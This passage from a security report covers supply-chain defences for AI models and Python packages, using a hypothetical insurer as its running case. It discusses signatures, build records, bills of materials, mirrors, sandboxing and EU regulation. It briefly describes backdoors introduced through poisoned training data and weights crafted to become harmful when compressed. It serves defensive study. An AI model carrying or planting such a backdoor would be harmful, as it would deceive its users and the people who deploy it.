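Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their changes with keys they manage themselves, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies that found such signatures on fewer than 2% of its models. Few publishers used PyPI's optional signatures either, and many of the signatures could not be verified, so PyPI dropped them. Maven Central, the main index for Java packages, requires signatures.

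Newer systems handle more of the signing for the publisher. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalog since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that signs models automatically during upload. OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026) also names IBM and Cohere as adopters. There appears to be no recent count of signed models across Hugging Face, where most companies would look for models first.

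Signature checking lags behind signing. In *Signing the Future*, an OpenSSF interview from July 2026, Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, still described checks inside PyTorch as a possible future step. Kliukovkin found that KServe, a widely used platform for running models on company servers, normally downloads a model at startup and runs it without checking its digest or signature. Kliukovkin has proposed adding both checks to KServe's downloader, but the proposal was still under review. Most companies therefore get no protection from a signature until someone writes the step that checks it.

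### What a signature proves

LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious release of October 2026. A customer who checked the signature could have confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM's pipeline, but could not have told from it that an attacker was controlling the pipeline.

The same limit applies to models. A publisher who unknowingly trained on poisoned documents would sign the backdoored weights in good faith. Meiklejohn and colleagues state that you can't tell from a signature alone what a model does or how it was made.

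The person checking a signature must also know whose signature to expect. Users of the OpenSSF tool enter the publisher's identity when they check a Sigstore signature. Whoever uploaded the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed it with their own account, and the check would have failed only for users who specified OpenAI as the publisher. Northmoor's publisher is a stranger, so a signature would show only that each new version came from the same publisher.

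In the Kaggle design, automatic signing uses the uploader's account on the hub as the signing identity. This requires no extra work from publishers, but an attacker who takes over that account could probably produce valid signatures too. A signature tied to a separate account would be harder to forge. It would also protect better against an intruder inside the hub, like those who got into Hugging Face in July. If such an intruder altered a signed model, the old signature would no longer match, and the intruder could not sign the altered version as the publisher.

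### Records of how a release was built

A build record is a signed statement of the source code, instructions and system that produced a file. It addresses a weakness exploited in both LiteLLM attacks, where the public source code was clean but the published package was not. SLSA, a software security framework, grades how trustworthy such records are.

In October, LiteLLM's pipeline fetched its code from a repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen. A build record could have exposed this if it listed the repository the pipeline used and a customer compared that name with the correct one. A record that listed only the project whose pipeline ran would have looked normal. What a record contains therefore matters more than whether a project publishes one.

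An outsider can get stronger evidence by repeating the build and checking whether the result is identical. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that Debian has made this possible for more than 96% of its packages on one common type of machine. Developers generally cannot repeat a model's training exactly, but compressing a model is a much shorter process. Compression is also often the step after which the signature is no longer useful, because the original developer signs the full model and many users run a compressed copy made by somebody else.

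Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of GGUF models, which are usually compressed. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and machine that produced the file. None of the model pages supplied the missing details either. In 148 of the repositories, an outsider could still obtain the original weights and any calibration data.

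The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four repositories with better documentation. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files in one popular 4-bit format. Seven of eight files matched bit for bit after the researchers worked out a compiler setting and, for some models, the exact compression recipe, neither of which the publishers had documented.

Repeating the compression would catch somebody who added a backdoor during that step, but not the attack in *Mind the Gap*. There, the attacker designs the original weights to become harmful when compressed, so repeating the compression faithfully would produce the same harmful file.

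### A bill of materials for one model

Northmoor's bill of materials for the search model could be quite short. Real ones use a standard format such as CycloneDX or SPDX, but the content would be roughly this:

| Item | Entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Account, model name and fixed revision | Did we download the model named in a warning? |
| Files | Name and digest of the weights, configuration and tokenizer | Do we have the altered file or the original? |
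| Parent model | Not stated by the publisher | Does a flaw in an older model affect ours? |
| Training data | Not stated by the publisher | Did the model learn from a poisoned dataset? |
| Software | Exact versions of PyTorch, Transformers and all their dependencies | Do we run a package with a new CVE? |
| Use | Policy assistant, with the date of its document index | Which product must we stop or rebuild? |

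The two empty entries are typical. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the descriptions of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a parent model and 7.1% named their training datasets. Some models have no parent, so the first figure could not reach 100%. Most models on the hub are obscure, and popular ones may have better descriptions. But a tool that builds an inventory from these descriptions cannot fill in what the publisher left out.

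A signature also doesn't show whether the publisher was honest. Meiklejohn and colleagues note that users have to trust a model's description. These figures measure the information available for an inventory, but apparently no one has a good measure of how accurate companies' finished inventories are. Maruseac's group hopes to generate inventories automatically from signed records made at each stage of training, which would be more reliable than asking staff to fill in a spreadsheet afterwards.

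### What an inventory does in an emergency

When a malicious release appears, a company must first find where it is installed. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *LiteLLM supply chain attack and securing Python dependencies*, a guide for programmers, says that a bill of materials cuts this search from hours to seconds. The figure is a practitioner's estimate, not a measurement, but it is plausible for a package like LiteLLM, which can be installed indirectly as a dependency of another package.

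Recording digests lets a company identify its installed copies more precisely. After the March attack, LiteLLM published digests for the releases it had audited, and a company could compare them with those it had recorded, even for a copy installed weeks earlier.

Northmoor would need to save a software list for every build, since a list of the software running today leaves out temporary build machines. Staff can use an inventory to work out where to look and which keys to replace. It cannot reveal unreported flaws or show whether an attacker used an installed copy to steal anything.

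The most useful search for models would start from a flawed source, such as a poisoned dataset, and find every model trained on it and every product that uses those models. OpenSSF says its GUAC tool, which combines inventories and signed records into one searchable map, could do this. But a dataset is named for only 7.1% of models, so most of the connections would be missing.

### Internal copies

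A company can also stop its servers from downloading anything directly from a public hub. At Northmoor, one person would download the search model, scan and test it, record its digest, and put it in internal storage where nobody can overwrite it. Every server would then fetch that copy. This protects against abandoned account names, moved labels and outages at the hub.

Whether an internal copy is safer depends on how files get into it. Ant Group's internal copy of Hugging Face included the malicious models that Zhao and colleagues found. A mirror that automatically copied each new PyPI package could have picked up LiteLLM's October release and kept distributing it after PyPI blocked the original. A company therefore needs to admit files carefully and be able to remove them quickly.

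Internal copies can also save time, which may persuade engineers to use them. With a file the size of a 70-billion-parameter model, Kliukovkin found that adding another server took 40.7 minutes when it downloaded the file from storage again, but 11.7 seconds when the machine already held a copy packaged as a container image. The first download of the image took up to twice as long as an ordinary download. Container images also have digests that a company's systems can check before starting the program.

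A check at startup does not detect later changes to a model. Kliukovkin notes that another program sharing the same storage could alter the model after the check, and that some restarts reuse the stored files without checking them again.

### Isolation and limited keys

If Northmoor has to open a pickle file from a stranger, an engineer can open it on a temporary machine with no network connection, passwords or access to company files, save the weights as safetensors, and then delete the machine. Many of the malicious models found on Hugging Face tried to contact an attacker's server or steal stored passwords. Both attacks would fail on an isolated machine, but isolation does not protect against a backdoor in the weights.

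The temporary machine should handle one model at a time. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite an attack on a service that converted other people's models to safer formats. Such a service opens files from many strangers, so one malicious file could affect the models converted after it.

Both LiteLLM attacks are good evidence for limiting the keys each program can reach. In March, if LiteLLM's developers had kept the publishing passwords out of the scanning step, the attacker who hijacked the scanner would have needed another way to get them. In October, a token limited to proposing code changes would not have let the attacker switch off the approval rules.

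Northmoor could apply the same idea to its gateway by giving each provider key a daily spending limit. If someone stole a key capped at $200 a day and the company noticed after three days, the thief could spend at most $600. The cap would not protect the questions and documents that pass through the gateway, so the company would still have to secure the server.

Restricting outgoing connections helps but gives less complete protection. A list of approved addresses would have blocked the March malware's first route for sending out stolen data, but probably not its fallback, GitHub, because build machines usually need to contact it.

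### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its main duties arrive in two stages:

| From | What the seller must do |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in the product, or of a severe security incident; send details within 72 hours and a final report later |
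| December 11, 2027 | Sell products without known exploitable flaws; check outside components with due care; keep a bill of materials; provide security updates, normally for at least five years |

These duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that sells the product under its own name. It is responsible for the whole product, even if others wrote most of the code. If it finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. For serious violations, regulators can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

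Northmoor's assistant is for its own staff, so the act would not treat the insurer as a manufacturer. If Northmoor sold the assistant to brokers in the EU as a program to install, the insurer would become a manufacturer and be responsible for the search model and the framework. The act usually does not cover a service that customers only use online, though other EU rules may.

The act mostly exempts unpaid developers. It does not apply to open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity, and volunteers who contribute code to someone else's project take on no duties. Foundations that support open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating with the authorities, and do not face fines. A company that sells a paid version of an open-source program, as LiteLLM's developers do, probably cannot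 rely on the exemption for that version.

The required bill of materials need only cover top-level dependencies, the ones a product uses directly. A seller could comply and still leave out a package like LiteLLM if it came in through an AI framework. The requirement is also written for software and includes no instructions for recording a model's parent or training data.

### Official guidance

Government guidance is more specific about models, but it is voluntary for most companies. Agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. It advises companies to use signatures and checksums to confirm where a model came from, and to inspect imported models in a secure development area before running them in their main systems.

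The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, from January 2025, asks organizations to keep an inventory of their AI components. It also says that an organization using a poorly documented model should be able to justify that choice in writing. Northmoor would have had to explain why it picked a search model from an unknown account, and an engineer writing that explanation might have looked for another model.

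### The paperwork objection

Critics argue that such duties mainly produce documents. In January 2026, the US Office of Management and Budget withdrew a requirement for federal agencies to collect security declarations from their software suppliers, saying it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. The history of signing partly supports this objection. Maven Central can require publishers to sign their packages, but it cannot make users check the signatures. Similarly, a company could produce a bill of materials for a regulator and never search it.

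Supporters can reply that the European act requires free security updates and rapid reports of attacks as well as documents. Voluntary efforts also have a poor record. The rate of signing on Hugging Face is low, and build information is missing from popular GGUF repositories. A duty to provide updates for five years gives sellers a financial reason to avoid abandoned components, whatever they write in their documents.

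The objection is strongest where a regulator checks only that a document exists. A better test would be to give a company the name of a package or model and time how long it takes to list every affected product. Europe's reporting duties are less than three months old and the other main duties do not apply for another year, so nobody can yet measure whether the act reduces harm.
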